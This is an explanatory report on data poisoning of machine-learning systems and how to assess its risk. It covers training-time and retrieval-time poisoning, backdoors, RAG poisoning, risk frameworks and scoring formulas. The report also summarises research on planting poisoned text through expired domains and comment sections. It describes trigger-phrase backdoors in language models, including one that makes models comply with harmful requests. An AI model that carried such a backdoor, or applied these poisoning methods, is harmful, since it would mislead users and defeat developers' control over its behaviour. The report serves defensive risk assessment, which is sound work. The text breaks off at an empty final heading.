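# Harms from data poisoning in training and in deployment, and how to assess the risk

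## What data poisoning is, in training and in deployment

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of data that a machine-learning system learns from, or stores and consults, so that its later outputs serve the attacker. Diagnostic programs, fraud detectors and chatbots all depend on data that other people wrote, and anyone who can write to that data has some influence over what the system does. Some attacks use the bad data to change the model itself, while others leave the model unchanged and corrupt a document that the software looks up. Both kinds can produce the same wrong answer, but they need different repairs, so anyone assessing the risk has to know which kind of attack is involved.

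### From pretraining to everyday use

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. For a model that sorts or predicts, the examples are usually records with the right answer, called the label, attached. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are trained in more stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US standards agency NIST, sets out the usual order.

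Developers begin with pretraining, in which they collect a huge quantity of text, much of it from the internet and of uneven quality, and adjust the model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a 520-billion-parameter model may need 11 trillion tokens, which is more than anyone can read through. Developers then fine-tune the model on a far smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples of good answers. After that, they use human feedback. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers adjust the main model towards answers that the second model scores highly.

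Deployment begins when the model goes into service. Its parameters normally stay fixed from then on, until somebody retrains it. Some operators retrain often, as in industrial plants, where signals drift in normal running and operators retrain their intrusion detectors on data from the plant itself. An intruder who imitates a corrupted sensor while the operators are collecting that data could teach the detector to ignore the real attack later. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which took in strangers' messages in 2016, is a better-known example of a system open to data from outsiders.

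A trained model can also draw on material outside its parameters. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents when a user asks a question and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. The search commonly uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Some assistants also keep a memory of a user's preferences or earlier conversations, which the software inserts into later ones. An agent, a model with tools for acting on its own, may fetch web pages or files as it works. The operator can therefore update the information the system uses without retraining the model, and so can anyone else who is able to edit the material.

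### One error, produced in two ways

Suppose a clinic measures a single blood marker. It has records for three healthy patients, with values of 2, 3 and 4, and three ill patients, with values of 7, 8 and 9. The training procedure takes the mean of each group, 3 and 8, and sets the cut-off midway between them, at 5.5. The trained model flags any patient above the cut-off as ill, so a new patient with a reading of 6 goes on to further tests.

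Now an attacker adds two false records with the label "healthy" and a value of 10. The mean of the healthy group rises to (2 + 3 + 4 + 10 + 10) / 5 = 5.8, and the cut-off rises to (5.8 + 8) / 2 = 6.9. The program does not flag the patient at 6, who goes home. All six genuine records still fall on the correct side of the new cut-off, so a clinic that checks its program against them finds nothing wrong. If the clinic later deletes the false records, the cut-off stays at 6.9 until someone recomputes it from clean data.

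Let the clinic change its method, so that the program does no training and reads the cut-off from a guideline page each time a patient comes in. The page gives 5.5. Someone alters it to 6.9, and the patient at 6 goes home exactly as before. This time, though, the fault ends when someone restores the page: the next patient at 6 gets a flag, with no retraining at all. (The patients who have already gone home are another matter.)

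The corrupted records are an example of training-time poisoning, which changes the model itself through pretraining, fine-tuning, feedback or retraining data. The altered page is an example of deployment-time poisoning, which changes stored material that a finished model retrieves in use, such as documents, web pages or its memory, without changing the model.

### Evasion, prompt injection and honest mistakes

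Evasion means altering a single input that the system is about to judge. In the clinic, it would mean tampering with one patient's reading so that a 6 arrives as a 5, while the cut-off remains correct. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between evasion and poisoning, with an attacker who can alter the training set but not the test item. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input, so it requires both corrupted training data and someone to supply the trigger. For this reason, Vassilev and colleagues single out backdoors as the attacks that need control over both the training data and the input. With a language model, the attacker may not need to control the input, since a trigger can be an ordinary phrase that innocent users type.

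Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a language model will process. It works because the model receives instructions and data in one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which is which. The user may type the planted instructions directly. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides them in a web page, an email or a document, and the user is often the victim.

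Data poisoning and prompt injection can overlap in systems that retrieve documents. *RAG Poisoning*, an entry in ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes an attacker planting false information or malicious instructions in a collection used for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). MITRE's *Retrieval Content Crafting* adds that planted content can work without any injection, because the user trusts what the system returns. A planted document that carries a command is therefore both deployment-time poisoning, because it sits in the retrieval collection, and prompt injection, because of what it contains. The distinction still matters for defence. Vassilev and colleagues list filtering instructions out of third-party text as one measure against indirect injection, but this would not catch a guideline page that gives 6.9 instead of 5.5, because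 the page contains no instruction.

Accidental bad data differs from poisoning only in intent. A clerk who twice mistypes 1.0 as 10 moves the clinic's cut-off as far as an attacker who does so deliberately. Vassilev and colleagues leave such accidents out of their taxonomy. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes a top-ten list of security risks for language-model applications, includes among its examples users who unknowingly feed in confidential information. Intent affects the probabilities in a risk estimate, because typing errors are scattered, while an attacker places errors where they are most useful to the attack and tries to hide them. It affects the repair much less, since the clinic has to find the bad records and recompute the cut-off in either case.

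An attacker may also alter a model's parameters directly, for example by publishing a doctored model for others to download. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as model poisoning. Like corrupted data, it can leave a backdoor in the model, but checks on the data will not find that backdoor.

### What attackers aim for

Researchers sort attackers' aims roughly into general degradation, targeted errors and backdoors. General degradation makes the system worse overall, until its owner can no longer rely on it. In the clinic example, six false records instead of two would raise the cut-off to about 7.8, and the program would then pass the real ill patient at 7 as healthy. This kind of damage shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, so Vassilev and colleagues consider it usually detectable.

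A targeted error affects only chosen cases. The two false records come close to this, since they change the classification only of readings between 5.5 and 6.9. Xu and colleagues study a stricter version, in which the attacker wants one particular image to receive one particular wrong label while every other prediction stays the same. Such an attack is almost impossible to detect from overall accuracy.

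BadNets (2017) is the standard early demonstration of a backdoor. It added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class, after which the classifier put any image with the patch into that class. The clinic's one-number rule is too simple to hold a backdoor. The clinic's records would need a second field, such as a ward code, which the model could learn to treat as a sign of health regardless of the marker's value. Deployment-time poisoning has no strict equivalent, because the model learns nothing from the documents it consults. However, an attacker can write a document that turns up whenever someone asks a particular question, and the effect on the person asking is similar.

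Some attacks don't fit these categories because they cause no general degradation and have no single target or trigger. In *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) describe one that changes how often two features occur together without changing how often each occurs. Suppose a training set contains 100 photographs of faces in which half the people smile, half wear glasses, and the two are unrelated, so each of the four combinations appears in 25 pictures. The attacker edits ten pictures that show only glasses to show both features, and ten that show only a smile to show neither. Now 35 pictures show both, 35 show neither, 15 show only glasses and 15 show only a smile. Smiles and glasses still appear in 50 pictures each, but the correlation between them has risen from 0 to 0.4. Mohus and colleagues tested attacks of this kind on two image generators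 and found that the generated pictures picked up the false association with no perceptible loss of quality. The attack is nearest to a targeted error, but its target is the relationship between two features, and the damage may only appear when someone trains another model on the generated pictures.

### The history of the word, and the dispute over it

The term "poisoning" was used loosely from the start. Spam filters of the early 2000s learned from users' mail which words marked a message as junk, and people spoke of "Bayesian poisoning" (after the statistics behind the filters) whenever spammers padded their messages to confuse the filters. At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on one such filter. Adding random words got only 0.04 percent of the altered messages through. The other attack worked, but he had to send 10,000 messages to a single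 user to learn which words would get spam past the filter. Present definitions would class this second attack as evasion, because he trained his own filter on the results, not the victim's. In the same year Stern, Mason and Shepherd, at Dalhousie University, put common English words into the spam that a filter trained on. The share of messages marked as spam that really were spam fell from 84 to 67 percent in one test and from 94 to 84 percent in another. Lowd and Meek found in 2005 that retraining defeated the attacks they tried, even when the retraining data contained poison. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and attacks on spam filters to 2008, but the Dalhousie experiment looks like an earlier case.

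Sources now disagree about whether poisoning can happen after training. Vassilev and colleagues limit the term to the training stage in their glossary, but they also call the corruption of a retrieval collection "knowledge base poisoning" and classify it as indirect prompt injection. OWASP titled an earlier entry, *LLM03*, "Training Data Poisoning", then dropped the word "training" from the title in 2025. The definitions changed less than the titles, since both cover pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding data. Because embeddings are also used in retrieval, readers could take either definition to include or exclude document collections.

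MITRE uses the term "poisoning" most broadly, extending it well beyond training. Besides *Poison Training Data*, its techniques include *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, which covers an assistant's memory and the thread of a conversation, and *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, which covers files that an attacker leaves where an agent's tools will fetch them.

From here on, this report uses "data poisoning" in the wide sense, which covers both training and deployment. An assessor who asked only about training would pass the second version of the clinic as safe, although anyone able to edit one page could cause its patients to be sent home. There is still good reason to distinguish the two mechanisms, since a defence that cleans a training set does not protect a guideline page that the system retrieves. The report therefore refers to "training-time" and "deployment-time" poisoning. Findings about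 "poisoning" in papers that use the narrow sense apply only to the training-time kind.

### Terms for measuring an attack

The poison count is the number of poisoned items, and the poison rate is their share of the data. The clinic's attacker poisoned two of eight records, a count of 2 and a rate of 25 percent. That rate is far higher than an attacker could expect to reach in a large data set.

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the system does what the attacker wanted. It means little without the number of tries. An attack that works 30 percent of the time on a single try has about a 97 percent chance of working at least once in ten independent tries. An average success rate can also mislead, because few attacks may perform close to it. Xu and colleagues ran 900 targeted attacks on pictures of aeroplanes, each with eight separately trained models and a poison rate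 of 1 percent. The average success rate was 78.94 percent, but 58.67 percent of the attacks succeeded every time, and 17.44 percent succeeded in less than 40 percent of their trials.

The exposure window runs from the first corrupted output until someone stops the fault. Suppose an intruder alters the clinic's page on Monday, the first patient with a reading between 5.5 and 6.9 arrives on Wednesday, and a nurse has the page restored on Friday. The window starts on Wednesday and lasts two days.

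This report classes harms as recorded, demonstrated or projected, depending on the evidence for them. Recorded harm has happened in the world. Demonstrated harm is an effect shown in an experiment, such as the mislabelled aeroplanes. Projected harm is inferred from a scenario or an estimate. If a paper produces a wrong output in the laboratory and describes how it could injure a hospital patient, the wrong output is demonstrated harm, but the injury is still projected.

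## How a poisoning risk assessment is structured

A poisoning risk assessment estimates how likely an attack is to succeed and how much harm would follow, so that the system's owner can decide what to protect first. There are usually too few recorded incidents to base these estimates on counts, so assessors combine evidence from demonstrated attacks with judgements about who might attack and how people use the system's answers. Working in a fixed order keeps those judgements separate, so a reader can challenge one without rejecting the rest.

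### The steps in order

The assessor starts by defining what the system includes and naming the decisions it affects, so that any harm can be linked to a specific decision. In the clinic with the blood marker, the system includes the program, the patient records, the guideline page, the people who can edit the records or the page, and the staff who act on the result. The decision is whether a patient goes on to further tests.

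The assessor next lists the ways poisoned data could enter the system: every source of training data, any model or data set from a supplier, and every source the system draws on in use. For each item, the assessor records who can change it and whether anyone checks the changes before the system uses them.

The assessor then names the attackers and the access each one has, and can use the terms in the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. For generative systems, they distinguish control over the training data, the model, or the resources the model reads while running from the ability only to send queries. They also distinguish white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, black-box attackers, who know little or nothing, and gray-box attackers, who fall in between. A clinic employee who edits the guideline page controls a resource and knows the cut-off. A former employee whose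 password still works has the same access and perhaps a stronger motive. A patient has neither the control nor the knowledge, so the assessor can set that pairing aside with a line of explanation.

To judge feasibility, the assessor asks whether a particular attacker could place enough bad data, whether the data would survive any filtering, and whether the system would then produce the output the attacker wants. The assessor also considers how much the attack would cost. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, estimates that an attacker could gain enough control over many web-scale data collections for roughly $1,000, and over one of them for $60, because anyone can buy the expired domains that host the data. Most other evidence on feasibility comes from experiments.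 The assessor has to record how each experiment differs from the real system in the amount of poisoned data, the number of tries and the attacker's knowledge, since Vassilev and colleagues call the results of papers in this field "routinely incomparable" because reliable benchmarks are lacking.

The assessor then traces the harm from the corrupted output to the person who reads it, the decision that person makes, and the injury or loss that follows. Other safeguards may interrupt this chain. For example, a doctor may distrust the result, or a second test may contradict it. Usually only part of the chain has been demonstrated and the rest is projected, so a good assessment states where the projection begins.

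The assessor scores each path only after these steps, using a formula or a scale, and then chooses controls. It helps to match each control to the part of the path it changes. Stricter editing rights make the attack less feasible, a second reader reduces the number of wrong outputs that people act on, and monitoring shortens the exposure window. The assessor then rescores the path with the controls in place and records the remaining risk, who accepted it, and which events should reopen the assessment. One such event is the addition of a new data source, since NSA and its partners call for fresh verification each time new data or user feedback enters the model.

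### What the published frameworks contribute

None of the four best-known documents covers all of these steps. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by type of system, stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which is most useful for listing entry points and identifying attackers. They deliberately do not address how an organisation should decide what to build or use given these attacks, and they do not recommend a tolerable level of risk, because that level depends on the use.

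MITRE's ATLAS catalogue groups techniques under tactics, meaning the attacker's immediate aims, and adds case studies. An assessor can use it to build an attack path and check that no step is missing. It lists both *Poison Training Data* and *RAG Poisoning* under persistence, the aim of keeping a foothold in the system. A planted document can keep affecting the system after its author has lost access. ATLAS gives no probability for any technique. OWASP's top ten ranks its entries for language-model applications in general, so a risk near the bottom of the list may be the worst one for a particular hospital.

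The guidance by NSA and its partners is strongest on controls. It follows six stages of a system's life, from planning to monitoring, and lists maliciously modified data as a risk at every stage except planning. Its ten practices include tracking where data came from, checking that files have not changed, using digital signatures, controlling access and continually assessing risk. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), names defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure among the guidance's intended readers. Most of the measures aimed specifically at poisoning concern training data, but general measures such as signatures and access controls would also protect a retrieval collection.

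Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, set out to supply what these documents lack: an automated method that scores attacks on a particular system. It covers many kinds of attack on machine learning, with poisoning as one of them. The five frameworks place the two stages differently:

| Framework | Corrupted training data | Corrupted documents in use | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Data poisoning | Indirect prompt injection | None |
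| MITRE | *Poison Training Data* | *RAG Poisoning* | None |
| OWASP | *Data and Model Poisoning* | Mainly *Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* | General ranking |
| NSA | Maliciously modified data | Same heading, with few specific measures | None |
| Shapira and colleagues | Attack on the training phase | Nearest category: manipulated input to a deployed model | 0 to 10 |

A supplier who claims to have covered "data poisoning" may mean only poisoning in training, so anyone judging an assessment should ask about each store of data by name.

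### How FRAME turns answers into a score

FRAME starts with a questionnaire, which the system's owner completes for one attacker at a time. It asks what the system does, what data it handles and what kind of model it contains. It then asks how easily the attacker could meet certain conditions, such as altering the training data or seeing the model's outputs, and how severe various consequences would be. ChatGPT rewords the general questions to fit the system, so that an owner with no expertise in attacks can answer them. The software converts the answers about conditions and consequences into numbers between 0 and 1.

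The software also holds a list of attacks, each linked to the conditions it depends on and the consequences it can produce. Suppose a poisoning attack depends on two conditions, which score 0.5 and 0.4, and the attacker can trigger it digitally without difficulty, which scores 1. FRAME multiplies these scores to get a feasibility of 0.2. It then takes the logarithm of each attack's feasibility and rescales the results so that the least feasible attack on the list gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1. If the original values range from 0.001 to 1, the 0.2 becomes about 0.77.

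FRAME next looks up how often similar attacks succeeded in published experiments. It uses only exact matches if there are any, and otherwise takes an average weighted toward closer matches. With a success rate of 60 percent, the likelihood is 0.77 × 0.6, or about 0.46. If an attack also has a physical version, such as tampering with a sensor, FRAME combines the two likelihoods into the chance that at least one version works.

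The last factor is impact, which Shapira and colleagues describe as rising with the number of consequences and their severity. One formula with this property subtracts each severity from 1, multiplies the results, and subtracts that product from 1. Two consequences with severities of 0.5 and 0.4 then give an impact of 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7. Multiplying likelihood by impact and then by 10 gives the attack a final score of about 3.2. The software sets the score to zero when an attack needs something the attacker cannot have, such as full access to a model that returns only decisions.

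Rescaling changes the ratios between feasibility values. An attack with an original feasibility of 0.01 is a twentieth as feasible as the one at 0.2, but after rescaling the two get 0.33 and 0.77. The scale is also fitted to each list, so the easiest attack always gets 1, even on a system where every attack is hard. A score of 3.2 can therefore help to rank attacks on one system, but it is not a probability and is a poor basis for comparing two systems.

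The success rates are also uncertain. Shapira and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o to extract them from academic papers published since 2010, and when they checked 50 records by hand, the average accuracy was 0.8. Computer vision accounts for 56 percent of the publications, so a hospital's text system may have few close matches. Researchers also tend to publish attacks that work, which probably pushes the rates up.

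Shapira and colleagues tested the method on six real systems, including an email security filter and a satellite communication system. The developers and researchers who had filled in the questionnaires consistently agreed with the top five attacks. Three experts then discussed each case together and gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. However, everyone had seen FRAME's rankings before judging them, and approving a plausible list is easier than producing the same list independently. The result is therefore evidence that informed people find the output reasonable, but little evidence that it predicts attacks. Having experts rank the attacks without seeing the scores, or comparing the scores with later incidents, would be a harder test.

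One of the six systems scores product reviews for an online shop, and the attacker can post reviews while posing as a buyer. FRAME ranked two evasion attacks highest, with scores of 5.984 and 5.593, followed by two attacks that slow the system down and one that copies the model. No poisoning attack made the top five, although the questionnaire covers how easily the attacker could get reviews into the training data. The paper omits the owner's answers for confidentiality, so readers cannot tell whether poisoning ranked low because the data was well protected or because of the scoring itself.

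The paper's method of crediting a defence makes the defence look better than it is, unless the attack always worked without it. Shapira and colleagues multiply the old score by the success rate that remains once the defence is in place, so a remaining rate of 30 percent cuts 5.984 to 1.795. But the old score already includes the attack's success rate before the defence. If the attack worked 60 percent of the time before and 30 percent afterwards, its score should halve, to about 3.0.

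### What the law asks, and how device makers score risk

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data, which the Act calls data poisoning, or pre-trained components, which it calls model poisoning. The article does not mention corrupted retrieval documents, but its general duty to resist interference with outputs seems wide enough to include them, so a provider would be unwise to treat them as exempt.

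The EU postponed these duties in 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed data poisoning among the threats to AI-enabled medical devices in draft guidance from January 2025. Such guidance does not bind manufacturers, but federal law requires makers of connected devices to submit a plan for finding and addressing security vulnerabilities after sale.

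Device makers usually assess risk under ISO 14971, an international standard that defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The manufacturer identifies a hazard and the sequence of events that could expose a patient to it, then estimates the chance that the hazardous situation arises and the chance that it leads to harm. In the clinic, these would be the chance that the program wrongly clears a patient and the chance that a wrongly cleared patient is injured. If the first is 1 in 1,000 and the second 1 in 50, the probability of injury is 1 in 50,000.

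The manufacturer then places the hazard in a grid of probability against severity, which ranges from negligible to catastrophic. Company policy, set in advance, determines which cells are acceptable. For hazards in the other cells, the standard ranks safer design first, then protective measures, then warnings to the user. The manufacturer then evaluates the remaining risk.

Estimating probability from test data works well for a part that wears out, since the manufacturer can test a thousand of them, but less well for an attack. In its separate guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices, the FDA advises manufacturers to judge security risks by how easily someone could exploit a weakness, because past data cannot be used to estimate the likelihood of an incident. The assessment still includes the severity of injury to the patient.

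### A working formula

A grid is enough for sorting hazards into groups. To decide how much to spend on a control, an assessor needs an estimate in units such as injuries or money:

expected harm per year = chance that an attack succeeds in a year × affected decisions per day × share corrupted × share acted on × exposure window in days × harm per decision

The chance of a successful attack is the chance that someone tries multiplied by the chance that at least one of their tries works. If there is a 10 percent chance that someone attacks this year, and the attacker would make five independent tries that each succeed 20 percent of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. The chance of a successful attack this year is then 10 percent of 67 percent, or about 6.7 percent.

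Affected decisions are those that depend on the part of the system under attack, so a hospital should leave out departments that do not use that part. The share corrupted is the fraction of those decisions for which the attack produces a wrong output. For a backdoor, this share depends on how often the trigger appears. The share acted on is the fraction of wrong outputs that people or machines follow. Harm per decision is the average harm across all wrong outputs acted on, including the many that do no damage.

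Suppose the clinic sees 200 patients a day and 4 percent of them have readings between the true cut-off and the false one. Staff follow the program 90 percent of the time, the fault lasts ten days, and one in 50 of the patients wrongly sent home suffers a serious injury. A successful attack would then cause 200 × 0.04 × 0.9 × 10 × 0.02 = 1.44 serious injuries. With a 2 percent chance of a successful attack each year, the expected harm is about 0.03 serious injuries a year. Both figures are projected harm, calculated from invented inputs. An assessment should report both, since 0.03 a year could result from frequent attacks that each do little harm or from rare attacks that do a lot.

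The exposure window is often the hardest factor to estimate, and it can vary more than any other. NSA and its partners suggest that slow changes in performance usually indicate drift, the normal decline of a model as its inputs change, and that abrupt changes indicate an attack. But a targeted attack can leave overall performance unchanged, so the assessor should not assume the window is short just because the clinic monitors accuracy.

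Multiplying averages can also give a badly wrong estimate when the factors are related. Suppose half of all attacks corrupt 50 percent of outputs and last one day, because everyone notices, while the other half corrupt 1 percent and last 100 days. The first kind corrupts the equivalent of half a day's output and the second a full day's, so the average is 0.75 days. Multiplying the average share, 25.5 percent, by the average window, 50.5 days, gives nearly 13 days, which is about 17 times too high. The assessor should run the formula separately for each kind of attack, then combine the results.

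### Objections to scoring likelihood, and some replies

Unlike floods, attackers choose their targets and respond to defences, but the formula doesn't account for this. Suppose the clinic puts the annual chance of an attack through its records at 2 percent and through its guideline page at 1 percent, and then secures the records completely. The calculated total falls from 3 percent to 1 percent, but if the same attackers turn to the guideline page instead, the actual chance stays at 3 percent. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made a similar criticism of formulas for terrorism risk in 2008, arguing that an attacker's choices depend on what the attacker knows and on what the defender does.

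One approach is to work backwards from the cost of a control. If the clinic values a serious injury at $500,000, a successful attack costs 1.44 times that, or $720,000. A control that would prevent the attack for $30,000 a year pays for itself when the annual chance of a successful attack is above about 4.2 percent. The clinic then only has to judge whether the probability is plausibly above or below that threshold. This still requires a judgement about the attacker, but it shows how much depends on that judgement. The calculation also has to count the control's effect on the whole system, or it too will be wrong if the attacker switches targets.

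Ordinal scores, which rank risks without measuring them, can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose an assessor rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two ratings. A risk with likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores 5, and a risk with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 6. If each level stands for a tenfold increase, the first risk is actually ten times larger than the second. Cox showed in another 2008 paper, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, that such grids can give higher ratings to smaller risks. Poisoning risks are especially prone to this error because their worst cases combine low likelihood with very high severity.

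Ranges avoid false precision while still showing the size of a risk, but they can be wide. If each of the formula's six factors could be three times too high or too low, and all the errors were in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 729. Independent errors partly cancel, so the likely range is a factor of about 15 in either direction. Even across a range that wide, a control may be worth buying at both ends. If it is worth buying at only one end, the assessor knows which factors to investigate first.

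Failures that affect many organizations at once are harder to handle. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a wide range of applications rely on a small number of foundation models, general-purpose models that other developers build on, so a vulnerability in one model may reach many applications. If 100 hospitals each have a 1 percent annual chance of a successful attack that harms ten patients, the expected harm is ten patients a year whether they use separate systems or share one. In a typical year, separate systems would lead to harm at one hospital or none, whereas a shared system would lead to no harm in 99 years out of 100 and harm to 1,000 patients at once in the other, more than the hospitals could treat by helping each other.

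Shared components weaken safeguards. If a drug-advice model and the program that checks it each miss a false statement 10 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, only 1 percent of false statements get past both. If both depend on the same poisoned source, the figure could be close to 10 percent. An assessor can account for this with a scenario in which the shared component fails everywhere at once, instead of multiplying the separate probabilities.

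The assessor can also use scenarios to rank attacks by worst case, comparing the harm each would cause if it succeeded. The ranking is useful only if it is limited to attacks that a named attacker could carry out with known access, because almost any medical system could kill someone in some unlikely scenario. In the clinic, each day of exposure would cause 0.144 serious injuries. An altered guideline page that someone restores after two days would cause about 0.3, while corrupted training records that stay hidden for 60 days would cause about 8.6. The clinic can therefore prioritize the records without a reliable probability for either attack, unless it has reason to think that an attack on them is at least 30 times less likely to succeed.

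## Judging the training stage: ways in and what an attack needs

To corrupt a model through its training data, an attacker has to get false data into the training set, include enough for the model to learn from, and hope that later training does not undo the effect. An assessor needs to address all three. Experiments have made the most progress on how much false data is needed, but even there the best-known figure, 250 documents, comes from tests of one simple behaviour in fairly small models.

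### Who can add to the training data

| Way in | Who controls it | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped web text | Site owners, then the crawler's operator and the developer | A page of their own, or permission to post on someone else's |
| Public data sets | The maintainers, and owners of any sites the data set links to | An accepted contribution, or a lapsed web domain |
| Shared pretrained models | Whoever publishes the model | A model that others choose to download |
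| Fine-tuning sets | The developer, contractors and annotators | A job or contract supplying examples |
| User feedback | The developer, though users supply the ratings | One or more user accounts |
| Retraining on live data | The operator, though outsiders' activity supplies the data | A part in the activity that the system records |
| Federated learning | Each participating institution | Control of one participant |
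| Insider access | Anyone with editing rights | Nothing further |

A hospital that downloads a language model, fine-tunes it on discharge letters and later retrains it on corrections from staff has at least three of these routes to examine. It also inherits any poisoning that happened before the download. The routes open to strangers usually give the attacker the least control. Someone who posts on a web page cannot tell whether a crawler will visit it or a filter will discard it. An annotator who writes 100 answers for a fine-tuning set can expect most of them to reach the model.

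In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) name contractors, annotators and data-set providers as the likely attackers at the fine-tuning stage. They also warn that adapters, small sets of extra parameters that people share and attach to a base model, can carry a backdoor into a model whose own training data was clean. In federated learning, several institutions train one model without pooling their data. Each sends the others only changes to the parameters, so nobody can inspect all the records.

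### The Pile as a model inventory

The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) provides a useful pattern for listing sources. Alber and colleagues went through the 22 subsets of The Pile, an open collection of text for training language models, and asked whether outsiders could get false information into each one if someone rebuilt the collection today. They counted a subset as vulnerable if it lacked peer review, expert verification, government vetting or a similarly rigorous check.

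They judged 15 subsets stable and seven vulnerable. The vulnerable ones are Common Crawl (a free archive of web pages), OpenWebText, GitHub, StackExchange, Hacker News, OpenSubtitles and YouTube Subtitles. The stable ones include the PubMed collections of medical research, patents, court opinions and Project Gutenberg's old books. A medical book from before 1919 may give dangerous advice, but nobody can now corrupt it deliberately.

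Another assessor could reasonably classify at least three of these data sets differently. Wikipedia counts as stable because of its reputation for moderation, although Alber and colleagues acknowledge that a well-timed edit could still get into a data set. Books3 counts as stable partly because members of an invitation-only library voted on its contents, while OpenWebText counts as vulnerable even though Reddit users' votes determined what went into it. The inventory is still worth copying because every verdict comes with a reason that readers can challenge.

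An assessor should also record the date of each copy and how much the system relies on it. On its own, the tally of 15 to seven is a poor guide to exposure, because the PubMed subsets hold most of The Pile's mentions of medical concepts, but Alber and colleagues found that Common Crawl contributes a significant share.

### From expired domains to comment sections

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed how outsiders could alter data sets that researchers were already using. Some publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the files themselves, so an attacker could buy expired domains on the list and change what they serve. The prices in the guidance by NSA and its partners are for this method. An attacker could also vandalize Wikipedia. Its editors usually reverse vandalism, but a snapshot taken before they do so preserves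 it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27 percent of Dolma, an open pretraining collection.

Researchers have since started to look at the web as a whole and to measure how much planted text survives a developer's filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, a later version of the collection, while Common Crawl supplies 97 percent. They therefore studied comment sections, which let strangers add text to pages they do not own.

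They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4 percent. To avoid harming real sites, they planted their own text in saved copies of the pages and ran the copies through software that builders of open models use. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8 percent passed a set of simple rules, 40.4 percent of those passed the language filters, and 47.1 percent of those passed a quality filter, so 5.5 percent passed all three. The chance that an attempt to plant text on a random page gets it into the training data is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 percent.

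An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final collection would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which about 6,500 would have a comment section. Automated software could do that, but the estimate probably makes the attack look easier than it is. The 6,500 pages (3.4 percent) include some where a moderator would delete the comment before the crawler arrived. The planted comments also averaged only 37.5 words, so 250 of them would total fewer than 10,000 words, far less text than the 250 documents in the best-known poisoning experiment.

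The filters also remove some kinds of poison more than others. Text in automated advertisements did not reach the training data, because it does not appear in the plain text that crawlers extract. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite the pages, as some developers do before training, this removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the false claims written as ordinary prose.

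### What 250 documents achieved

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing power, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared.

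The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output after ordinary prompts with its perplexity after the same prompts plus the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and they treated a rise of more than 50 as a visible breakdown. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 documents.

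The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked about as well on the larger model, even though the poisoned share of its training data was about 22 times smaller. The demonstrated harm is modest, since the attack only makes the model produce nonsense after a phrase few people would type.

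Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They tried poison rates from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the German task. Success passed 80 percent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the full set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Tan and colleagues tested a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests, and found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples in sets of 1,000 to 10,000.

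### A backdoor that issues commands

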